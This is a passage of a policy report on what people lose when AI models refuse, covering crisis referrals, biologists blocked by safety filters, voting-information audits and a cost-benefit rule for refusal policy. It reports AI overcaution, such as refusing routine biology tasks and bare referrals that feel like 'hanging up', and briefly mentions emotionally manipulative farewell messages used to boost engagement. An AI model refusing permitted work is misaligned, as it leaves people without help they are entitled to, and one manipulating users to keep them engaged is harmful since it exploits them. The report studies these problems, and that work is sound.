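Several users objected to referrals that took no account of their circumstances. A woman with a disability worried that calling 988, the US crisis line, could bring police to the home of someone who didn't need them. The line had once checked her location, which she considered an invasion of privacy. She also found suggestions to take a walk outside insensitive to disabled people. The man who had mentioned alcohol felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor, since he already knew he could. Another user said people would turn to humans instead of AI if mental health care were free or very cheap. The man who came to accept his referral considered himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

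The professionals generally supported referrals. One argued that nobody can predict how a distressed person will interpret a chatbot's reply, so deferring to a human is the safest default. Another pointed out that a professional in the room can observe a person's mood. They also recognized the risks. One said that giving only a crisis number can feel as if the AI is "hanging up", and another said that a depressed person might conclude that even the AI doesn't want to help.

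The two groups seem to disagree partly because they have different situations in mind. The professionals were mainly concerned with crises, where a bad reply could do serious harm. Some of the users' complaints were about conversations with no emergency, where a referral prevents much less harm. The interviews provide little evidence on how often a referral in a crisis leads to help, and the low click-through from search warnings to helplines is a poor guide to this.

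Both groups wanted referrals to fit the person better, for example by naming local services. One professional suggested asking whether the person would be more likely to use 988 or a text line. The answer could also reveal an obstacle, such as fear of the police. In Nepal and colleagues' test, chatbots rarely asked what was stopping the user from seeking help.

A professional also said that when she has to report a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels betrayed and decides to tell her nothing more, but she has a chance to rebuild trust. A chatbot user who reacted the same way might leave suicidal thoughts out of the next conversation, and the log would show an ordinary chat. None of the six users reported doing this.

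### Biologists who meet a block

Biologists have complained about refusals throughout 2026. In a benchmark by Wintermute et al. (2026), AI systems refused 7% to 74% of routine biology tasks, mostly because of filters outside the model. LatchBio's summary of the work, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, quotes Patrick Boyle, one of the project's partners, who described his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration."

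A thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, contains more detailed accounts:

- An academic left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working overnight before a deadline, and it stopped with a biosecurity warning. Asking for whatever part of the answer was allowed produced the same warning. The academic was considering cancelling a subscription of about three years.
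- A virologist in Taiwan asked whether the acidity inside cells changes during a viral infection. After a block, the virologist reported being forced to switch to other AI services. OpenAI offers eligible researchers "trusted access" with fewer restrictions, but the virologist's university had no institutional account through which to apply.
- A diabetes researcher planned to return to Claude after losing patience with delays and occasional blocks.
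- A doctoral student in immunology still considered OpenAI's model the best at following instructions, but felt "limited for half of my work."

Only the virologist describes switching as already happening. The academic and the diabetes researcher wrote about what they might do, and people who threaten to cancel often stay. The student's account suggests that someone may also keep the subscription but stop using it for part of their work, which a count of cancelled accounts would miss.

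Refused users sometimes continue their work with another company's model. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher describes responding to the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease. ChatGPT and Claude limited their help with choosing viral sequences. DeepSeek helped design the vaccine's epitopes, the parts the immune system recognizes, and the researcher was ready to prepare them for testing. Nobody yet knows whether the design works or whether ChatGPT or Claude would have produced a better one.

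Anthropic has acknowledged that its safeguards affect legitimate biologists. In August 2026 it wrote that it had expected many false positives when it launched Fable 5, and had accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Its classifier deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Even after that month's improvements, the company said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic's account is stronger evidence than a forum thread that the problem is widespread, but the company did not report how many people the false positives affected or what those people did next.

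### One question put to six models

Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026) describes a small test that shows how easily an expert can replace a refused answer. They asked six models to research a method for finding microbes in patient samples. The method uses saponin, a soap-like compound, to break open human cells so that an enzyme can remove their DNA. The models had to explain how saponin acts on the cells and why the method works best in a salty solution.

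Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Anthropic's older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the subject well, wrote the question and graded the answers. The table shows each model's highest-graded attempt.

| Model | Grade | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 85% | $0.99 | 27 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | $0.05 | 3.5 min |
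| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | $2.15 | 7.4 min |
| GLM 5.3 | 75% | $0.36 | 4.6 min |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 70% | $0.07 | 14.1 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | $0.02 | not given |

For this question, someone refused by Opus 5.5 could have gotten a good answer from DeepSeek in under four minutes for five cents. It would be that quick and cheap partly because Constantinides and Quick already had software that could send the same request to any of the models. A student who pays for one chatbot and has never tried another would need longer.

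A test with one question and one grader cannot establish which model is best. The post doesn't mention hiding the models' names from Quick, and the same model's grades varied between attempts. At a lower effort setting, DeepSeek scored 60% because it missed an important effect of the salt that the question asked about. Quick could spot the gap, but a newcomer might have accepted the answer and reported the question as solved. The test shows that a good substitute existed, but not how often people who need one find it and recognize it.

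### What a wider survey can add

No survey described here covers what a broad sample of scientists did after an AI refusal, but a survey about paywalls shows what one could find. In *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 376 researchers in 76 countries what they do when a paywall blocks them from a paper.

| Response or consequence | Global North | Global South |
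|---|---|---|
| Ask a colleague at another institution | 35% | 47% |
| Use an interlibrary loan | 26% | 14% |
| Give up and use a different paper | 46% | 36% |
| Drop a line of inquiry | 9% | 12% |
| Change the topic of a student's thesis | 2% | 9% |

Researchers in the Global North gave up on a paper more often than those in the Global South but reported the most serious consequences less often. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that researchers in the North may have had good substitutes, while those in the South may have needed that particular paper. Giving up on one source is therefore a poor measure of lost inquiry, and the same could be true of giving up on one assistant.

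The survey also included people with few access problems, such as the 13% of researchers in the Global North who never encountered a paywall they couldn't get past. A forum thread about blocked papers would probably have missed them. But the percentages count researchers rather than papers, and one person could report several responses. They don't measure how likely a blocked paper is to end a line of inquiry, and they should not be used as estimates for AI refusals.

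### Who is missing from the accounts

Small sets of interviews can easily miss even fairly common outcomes. A random sample of six users would have an 82% chance of including someone who did something that a quarter of users do, but only a 47% chance if one in ten do it. In such a sample, one case in six, like the woman who moved to Gemini, would be compatible with a true share anywhere from below 1% to 64%. The users in Tang and colleagues' study also volunteered, which adds error that these figures don't include.

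Online complaints have a stronger bias. As an invented example, suppose an assistant refuses 1,000 people, and 700 find an answer elsewhere, 200 give up quietly and 100 switch providers in anger. If 20% of the angry group and 1% of everyone else post about it, there will be 29 posts, 20 of them from people who switched. Most people would seem to have switched, although only a tenth did. The 200 who gave up would account for two posts. People who give up quietly are also the least likely to join a study or answer an interviewer.

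People who didn't recognize a refusal are even harder to find. When Tang and colleagues searched Reddit and the news for cases, some users had written only that the chatbot had "stopped working". Someone who receives partial compliance and notices nothing wrong has no complaint to post.

### A short survey after a refusal

A company could reach many of these people by choosing refusals at random from its logs and contacting the users a few days later. Four questions would be enough:

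| Question | Possible answers | What it helps estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Did you get an answer you could use? | Yes; partly; no, and I still need one; no, but I no longer need one | The substitution rate |
| Where did you get it? | The same assistant; another assistant; a website; a person; a service the assistant suggested | Retries, displacement and successful referrals |
| How long did it take? | Minutes; hours; days | Delay |
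| Would you ask this assistant something similar again? | Yes; only in different words; no | Discouragement |

For comparison, the company should send the same survey to people who asked similar questions and received full answers. The sample should include people whose requests the assistant only partly fulfilled, identified from its replies. The company should send invitations by email as well as through the app, because app invitations alone would miss people who had stopped using the assistant.

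The response rate matters more than the number of invitations. Suppose the company contacts 1,000 people, 200 reply, and 65% of those found an answer. Depending on what happened to the other 800, the true share among all 1,000 could be from 13% to 93%. If 800 people had replied and 65% of them had found an answer, the range would be 52% to 72%.

One remedy is to choose 100 of the 800 people who didn't reply at random and pay them enough that nearly all respond. If half of those 100 had found an answer, the estimate for everyone surveyed would be 53%, compared with 65% among the people who replied at first.

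People can be wrong about whether an answer was good, as the weaker DeepSeek attempt shows, so the survey could invite them to paste in what they found for an expert to check. The company could also compare people's answers to "Would you ask again?" with what they later did. Like the experiment and the browsing panel proposed earlier, the survey would not measure deterred inquiry.

Conversations about suicide need a different approach, because an automated email could be seen by someone who shares the account or arrive at a dangerous moment. One professional in Tang and colleagues' study suggested that the chatbot itself follow up on a referral by asking whom the person had called. This would gather much of the same information, but it might also prompt the person to call. The results would then reflect a referral plus a reminder, and would probably look better than those for a referral alone.

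## Counting lost inquiry in refusal policy

Developers acknowledge in writing that refusals have costs, but their policies describe those costs in general terms. To decide what to refuse, developers would need to compare the answers people lose with the harm that refusals prevent.

### How developers describe the trade-off

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on October 29, 2026, organized around five values. A refusal that leaves a user without an answer could count against two of them, harm minimization and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that harm minimization includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that human agency means strengthening people's ability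 to understand, choose and act for themselves.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

The previous year's text, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is more specific about refusals. It aims to balance access to legitimate uses of information against the risk of real harm, and it marks some unhelpful replies as violations. One is a bare "I can't help with that" to a man who wants his political views challenged, and another only tells someone chopping vegetables to consult a professional about knife technique.

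Some of these OpenAI rules take into account whether the user could get the same help elsewhere, while others disregard it. The 2025 text allows a model to translate or reformat restricted material that the user has supplied, because the user already has it and many other tools could do the same job. But it forbids giving out private information about people even when that information is online. It also requires the model to refuse anyone who reveals an illicit purpose, even if the same information would be acceptable in another context. For example, a model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who is just asking, but not for someone who wants to buy explosives to fill it. This refusal prevents almost no harm, since the formula is in any geometry textbook, but OpenAI's reason for it is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

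OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a change in September 2025 from the old style of refusal to "safe completion". Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the training method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They penalize unsafe content in the reply and reward safe replies for being helpful, which can include offering an alternative, instead of training the model to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. They want to reduce unhelpful refusals of questions with both harmless and harmful uses. They measured the replies but not what users did afterwards. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant had reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, but gave no figures.

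Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, treats failing to help as a real loss. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best policy for the whole group, considering among other things how much its help adds to what is freely available. It should also tell people what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and should not present a weakened answer as its best effort. These instructions come close to the idea of lost inquiry, though Anthropic gives no estimates.

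Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app are less detailed about refusals. Their stated goal is for the app to be as helpful as possible while avoiding output that could cause real-world harm or offence. None of these policies includes data on how often people who were refused found an answer after leaving the conversation.

### From Chow's rule to a rule for refusals

Engineers worked out when a machine should decline to answer long before chatbots existed. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow analysed character-recognition systems that could reject a character instead of guessing. Let *p* be the chance that the best guess is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong guess and *d* the cost of rejecting. The system should reject when:

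p × C > d

If a mistake is ten times as bad as a rejection, the system should reject any character it has more than a 10% chance of getting wrong.

A fixed penalty for rejection makes sense when a person or a second scan will deal with the rejected character. An assistant that refuses a question usually doesn't pass it to anyone else, so the loss depends on whether the person finds an answer elsewhere, which varies with the question and with who is asking. Answering is also different, because even a correct answer can cause harm if the person misuses it.

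For a given type of question, a developer could therefore compare two quantities:

harm prevented = harmful requests × (chance of harm if answered − chance of harm if refused) × cost of one harm

value of lost inquiry = legitimate requests × (chance of an adequate answer if answered − chance of one if refused) × value of one answer

Refusing is better when the harm it prevents is greater than the value of the lost inquiry. The chance of harm if refused is the chance that the harm happens anyway, through another source or a successful retry. The chance of an adequate answer if refused is the substitution rate in the lost-inquiry formula.

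A more complete comparison would also count the harm that refusals prevent when the assistant's wrong answers could hurt people with legitimate questions. If people take longer to find an answer after a refusal, it would count that delay along with the lost inquiry.

This is a rule for setting policy, not a calculation for the assistant to make in each conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, or how they will use the answer. A developer can still estimate averages for a type of question without knowing what kind of person sent a particular message.

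### When the answer is easy to find elsewhere

A refusal prevents little harm when the information is already easy to find online, and people often give this as a reason for an assistant to answer. But people with legitimate questions also lose little from such a refusal.

Let *t* be the share of harms that would happen anyway after a refusal, and *s* the share of adequate answers that legitimate users would recover. Refusing is better when:

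(1 − t) × harm caused by answering > (1 − s) × value of the answers given

If *s* and *t*, the shares of the two groups that find a substitute, are equal, they change the size of the difference between the two sides but not which side is greater. This is true whether both shares are 50% or 90%, so the availability of substitutes doesn't by itself settle whether to refuse. As both shares approach 100%, though, almost the only remaining effects of a refusal are delay and annoyance, which favour answering.

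Deciding whether to refuse is harder when one group can find substitutes more easily than the other. A determined wrongdoer may try five models, while someone with a passing question gives up after one. Refusing then stops more legitimate inquiry than harm. The opposite can happen with specialized knowledge. A microbiologist may have colleagues, a library and the training to recognize a bad answer, all of which a malicious beginner lacks. Refusing could then prevent a good deal of harm while hindering the microbiologist only a little.

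These patterns are plausible but have not been measured. A person who intends harm may not use a substitute even when one exists. Someone acting on impulse, for example, may stop at a small obstacle when the information is only one search away.

People with legitimate questions also differ in their access to other sources. In the invented example from the start of the report, an assistant refuses 1,800 legitimate questions. 65% of the people still find an answer, compared with 85% if the assistant had helped, so 360 answers are lost. Suppose half of the 1,800 are professionals with colleagues to ask, and 75% of them find an answer. The other half depend more on the assistant, and only 55% find one. The professionals then lose 90 answers and the others lose 270, three quarters of the total, a difference that the overall average doesn't show.

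The rule as written counts every lost answer equally, so it would give the same result if the loss were spread evenly. A developer who cares about the difference could give more weight to answers lost by people with few alternatives, or cap the loss for any one group.

### A policy decision in numbers

In the same invented case, the assistant refuses 2,000 of 100,000 questions, and the 200 that are not legitimate come from people with harmful purposes. Suppose that 10% of those people would cause harm if they got an answer, or 20 harms. If half of these harms would happen anyway, refusing prevents ten harms but loses 360 answers, or 36 lost answers for each harm prevented.

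The developer then has to judge whether one harm is worse than 36 people going without an answer. A death clearly is for most questions, but a rude joke probably isn't.

The share of harms that would happen anyway is the most uncertain number here, because the surveys and browsing panels proposed earlier would not measure it. The last three columns of the table give the number of answers lost for each harm prevented, using different values of this share and three substitution rates for legitimate users.

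| Harms that happen anyway | Harms prevented | 75% of legitimate users find an answer | 65% find one | 40% find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 9 | 18 | 41 |
| 50% | 10 | 18 | 36 | 81 |
| 80% | 4 | 45 | 90 | 203 |
| 95% | 1 | 180 | 360 | 810 |

Moving from 50% to 95% in the first column multiplies the number of answers lost per prevented harm by ten. Lowering the substitution rate from 75% to 40% multiplies it by 4.5. A developer can use such a table without exact figures. If it would accept losing 1,000 answers to prevent one harm, it should refuse in every case shown, and if it would accept losing only five, it should answer in every case. More evidence would matter if the number it would accept is between these two.

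The result also depends on how broadly the developer defines a type of question. The 2,000 refusals might include 500 about medicine doses and 500 about locks, with very different chances of harm. A single calculation for all 2,000 could justify refusing questions that the developer ought to answer. Similarly, a developer considering a stricter filter should compare the harm and the lost inquiry among only the additional questions it would catch, since the average over the questions already caught may favor refusal much more strongly.

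### Questions about voting

The example assumes that the assistant would usually have given a good answer. Questions about elections show why a developer has to check.

Some of these questions ask whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter in Los Angeles County, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude how she should vote. Claude declined, but when she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups, it gave her a list of voter guides. She could continue her inquiry because she knew what to ask for instead. This is one person's experience, and someone without a political affiliation might not have known how to reword the question.

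Other people ask when, where and how to vote, and could lose their vote if the answer is wrong. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization. They asked each model 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search available. Analysts compared the replies with full answers compiled mainly from official sources.

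In English, 71% of the replies were accurate and complete and 12% were outdated or wrong, compared with 55% and 18% in Spanish. Most of the remaining replies had the right basic answer but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. In one frequent mistake, five of the six models gave Arizona voters five business days after the election to fix a signature that doesn't match the one on file, when the rule for 2026 is five calendar days.

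Another audit, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, found fewer errors in tests of ChatGPT and Google AI in late 2025 and early 2026. Between the first and second rounds, the rate of verifiable factual errors fell from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to zero for Google AI. But according to the center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, ChatGPT named the state's election website in only 39.4% of answers and Google AI in 55.6%. ChatGPT also gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90% of queries about races for governor.

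The audits probably differ partly because de la Fuente and colleagues tested more models and chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute. Their results are not a national average, and each question was asked only once per model and language. Still, both audits found many incomplete answers. Just before the November election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

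Suppose an assistant stopped answering practical voting questions and only gave a link to the state's website. Voters who followed the link and found the right page would get a complete answer. For the link to do as well as the six models did on average, 71% of English speakers and 55% of Spanish speakers would have to find that page. If a misleading answer is counted as being as bad as the loss of an adequate one, a weight invented for this example, the required shares fall to 59% and 37%.

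The required share also depends on the model. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, and Meta's Muse Spark to 61%. A referral that improves on Muse Spark's answers could be much worse than GPT-5.5's. The lower threshold for Spanish speakers is not a good reason to refuse them more often, because an official website may also be harder to use in Spanish, and refusing would leave the language gap in place.

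A more selective policy could apply Chow's idea to each reply, with the assistant answering when its search returns a current official page and otherwise referring the person to the election office. De la Fuente and colleagues found that only a third of answers without a cited source were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. Including the link with every answer would also help people who want to check, although the fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests that people don't check more often when the chatbot is wrong.

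A poor answer can end a search. AI Democracy Projects (2024) warned that a series of partly correct and partly misleading answers could make voting seem so complicated that people give up. Although this effect was predicted rather than measured, it is a reason to give the same survey to people who got an answer and people who were refused.

### Objections to counting lost inquiry

One objection is that companies would use the rule to justify refusing less in order to keep customers. Kireyev calls refusals a "churn driver", meaning that they make users leave a platform, and cites earlier research in which about 45% of long-term departures from a chatbot followed a single failure to make progress. A developer that treated every departure as a loss would have a reason to answer harmful requests, because the people who send them are customers too.

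The rule avoids this by counting adequate answers to legitimate questions. The total doesn't rise when a wrongdoer stays or fall when a person with a toothache leaves for the NHS website. Retention can also rise for bad reasons. Kireyev cites experiments by De Freitas and colleagues (2025) in which emotionally manipulative farewell messages increased engagement after people said goodbye. OpenAI has committed to optimizing replies for user benefit, not revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Outsiders could use estimates of lost inquiry to help check whether a company's refusal policy matches such a promise.

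User satisfaction is also a flawed measure of adequacy. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues preferred false answers to refusals, so a developer who relied on ratings would reward confident mistakes. Experts would have to check at least a sample of the answers. Checking is expensive for open-ended questions but cheap for facts such as a daily dose limit or a registration deadline.

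Catastrophic risks are harder to handle because the right decision can depend on differences in probability too small for anyone to measure. Suppose a biological attack would be as bad as losing ten million answers. If refusing the 2,000 questions lowers the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit equals 1,000 answers, well above the 360 lost. If refusing lowers the chance by only 1 in 100,000, the benefit equals 100 answers, and the developer should answer.

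A developer can reasonably adopt a fixed rule against helping with biological weapons, whatever the estimated loss of inquiry. The estimate can still help the developer decide how far the rule should extend. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, most of the biology-related fallbacks in its tests disappeared. Many of them had evidently concerned questions that the company was willing to let its newer model answer. An estimate could show which parts of such a safety margin block the most inquiry.

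The law sometimes requires a particular response, regardless of any estimate of lost inquiry. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs, to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

The operator must still decide what else to include in the reply, which service to name, and whether to repeat the referral after the person declines it. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested differed greatly on the last point. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number could rise because more people got help or because a chatbot repeated its referrals, so it would be more informative alongside an estimate of how many people reached a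 service.

### Options between answering and refusing

A developer doesn't have to choose between a full answer and a bare refusal. The alternatives affect different parts of the rule.

| Option | What it changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Explained refusal | Raises the chance that a legitimate user rewords the question successfully or knows what to look for | A harmful asker learns what to reword |
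| General answer that discloses its limits | Gives some people enough at once and tells the rest to keep looking | The general part may help a harmful asker |
| Specific referral | Raises the chance of an answer elsewhere and shortens the search | People may not follow it, or the service may be closed |
| Verified access | Takes approved professionals out of the refused group | People without an institution remain in it |

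An explanation helps most when it prompts people to say why they are asking, although in the simulated conversations of *Useless but Safe?* this also led to more harmful content. The assistant could instead ask people about their purpose. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues wanted something similar, with the chatbot working out their intent with them in stages. But under the 2025 Model Spec, a model should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse, presumably because anyone can give a harmless answer. Which policy is better depends on how many legitimate users would get an answer they would otherwise be refused, for each harmful user who lies.

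For the paracetamol question, the assistant could give a general answer explaining that the safe amount depends on weight and other medicines, then tell the user that it has left out the numbers and that they are in the leaflet. But if anyone who opens the packet can read the dose in the leaflet, leaving out the numbers may prevent little harm, and a full answer could be even better.

The gain from a specific referral depends on how many people follow it, and very few users of the Pornhub chatbot did.

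Companies have expanded verified access during 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists two levels for approved cybersecurity defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In October, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Rosalind Research for the life sciences. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, both the organization and the individual users need approval, and the model is not available in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

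The share of lost inquiry that such programmes recover could be smaller than the share of refused people they cover. If all 900 professionals in the invented example got access, half of the refused people would get their answers, but the loss would fall only from 360 to 270, because professionals already had better substitutes. Their answers may be worth more, though, if they are developing a vaccine. Professional status also doesn't guarantee access, as in the case of the virologist in Taiwan whose university had no suitable account.

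### What a developer could publish

Developers already publish over-refusal rates, and OpenAI has released a set of tests for how closely its models follow the Model Spec. To these they could add a short table on what happened after refusals, based on the random follow-up survey and comparison group proposed earlier. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Group | Legitimate questions refused | Adequate answer if answered | Adequate answer within a week of refusal | Time until half had one | Answers lost |
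|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 900 | 85% | 75% | 4 minutes | 90 |
| Other users | 900 | 85% | 55% | 2 hours | 270 |
| All | 1,800 | 85% | 65% | 15 minutes | 360 |

The recovery rate is the share of refused people who had an adequate answer within a week. The median time to an adequate answer should be calculated over all refused people, including those who never found one, because an average over successful searches alone would look better if the slowest searchers gave up.

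The company could practically divide users by language, country, and whether they pay, because it usually has this information. Education and access to professional advice may matter more, but the survey would have to ask about them. The company should combine small groups to protect privacy, particularly for questions about health or crime. It should also publish the survey's response rate, how it decided which questions were legitimate, and who judged the answers.

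A developer could raise the recovery rate by refusing more legitimate questions that are very easy to answer elsewhere. Suppose it refuses another 1,800 such questions, and 84% of the people who asked them find an answer. The overall recovery rate rises from 65% to 74.5%, but the number of lost answers also rises, from 360 to 378, and 1,800 more people have to look elsewhere or try again. The table therefore needs the number of refusals and the number of lost answers as well as the rate.
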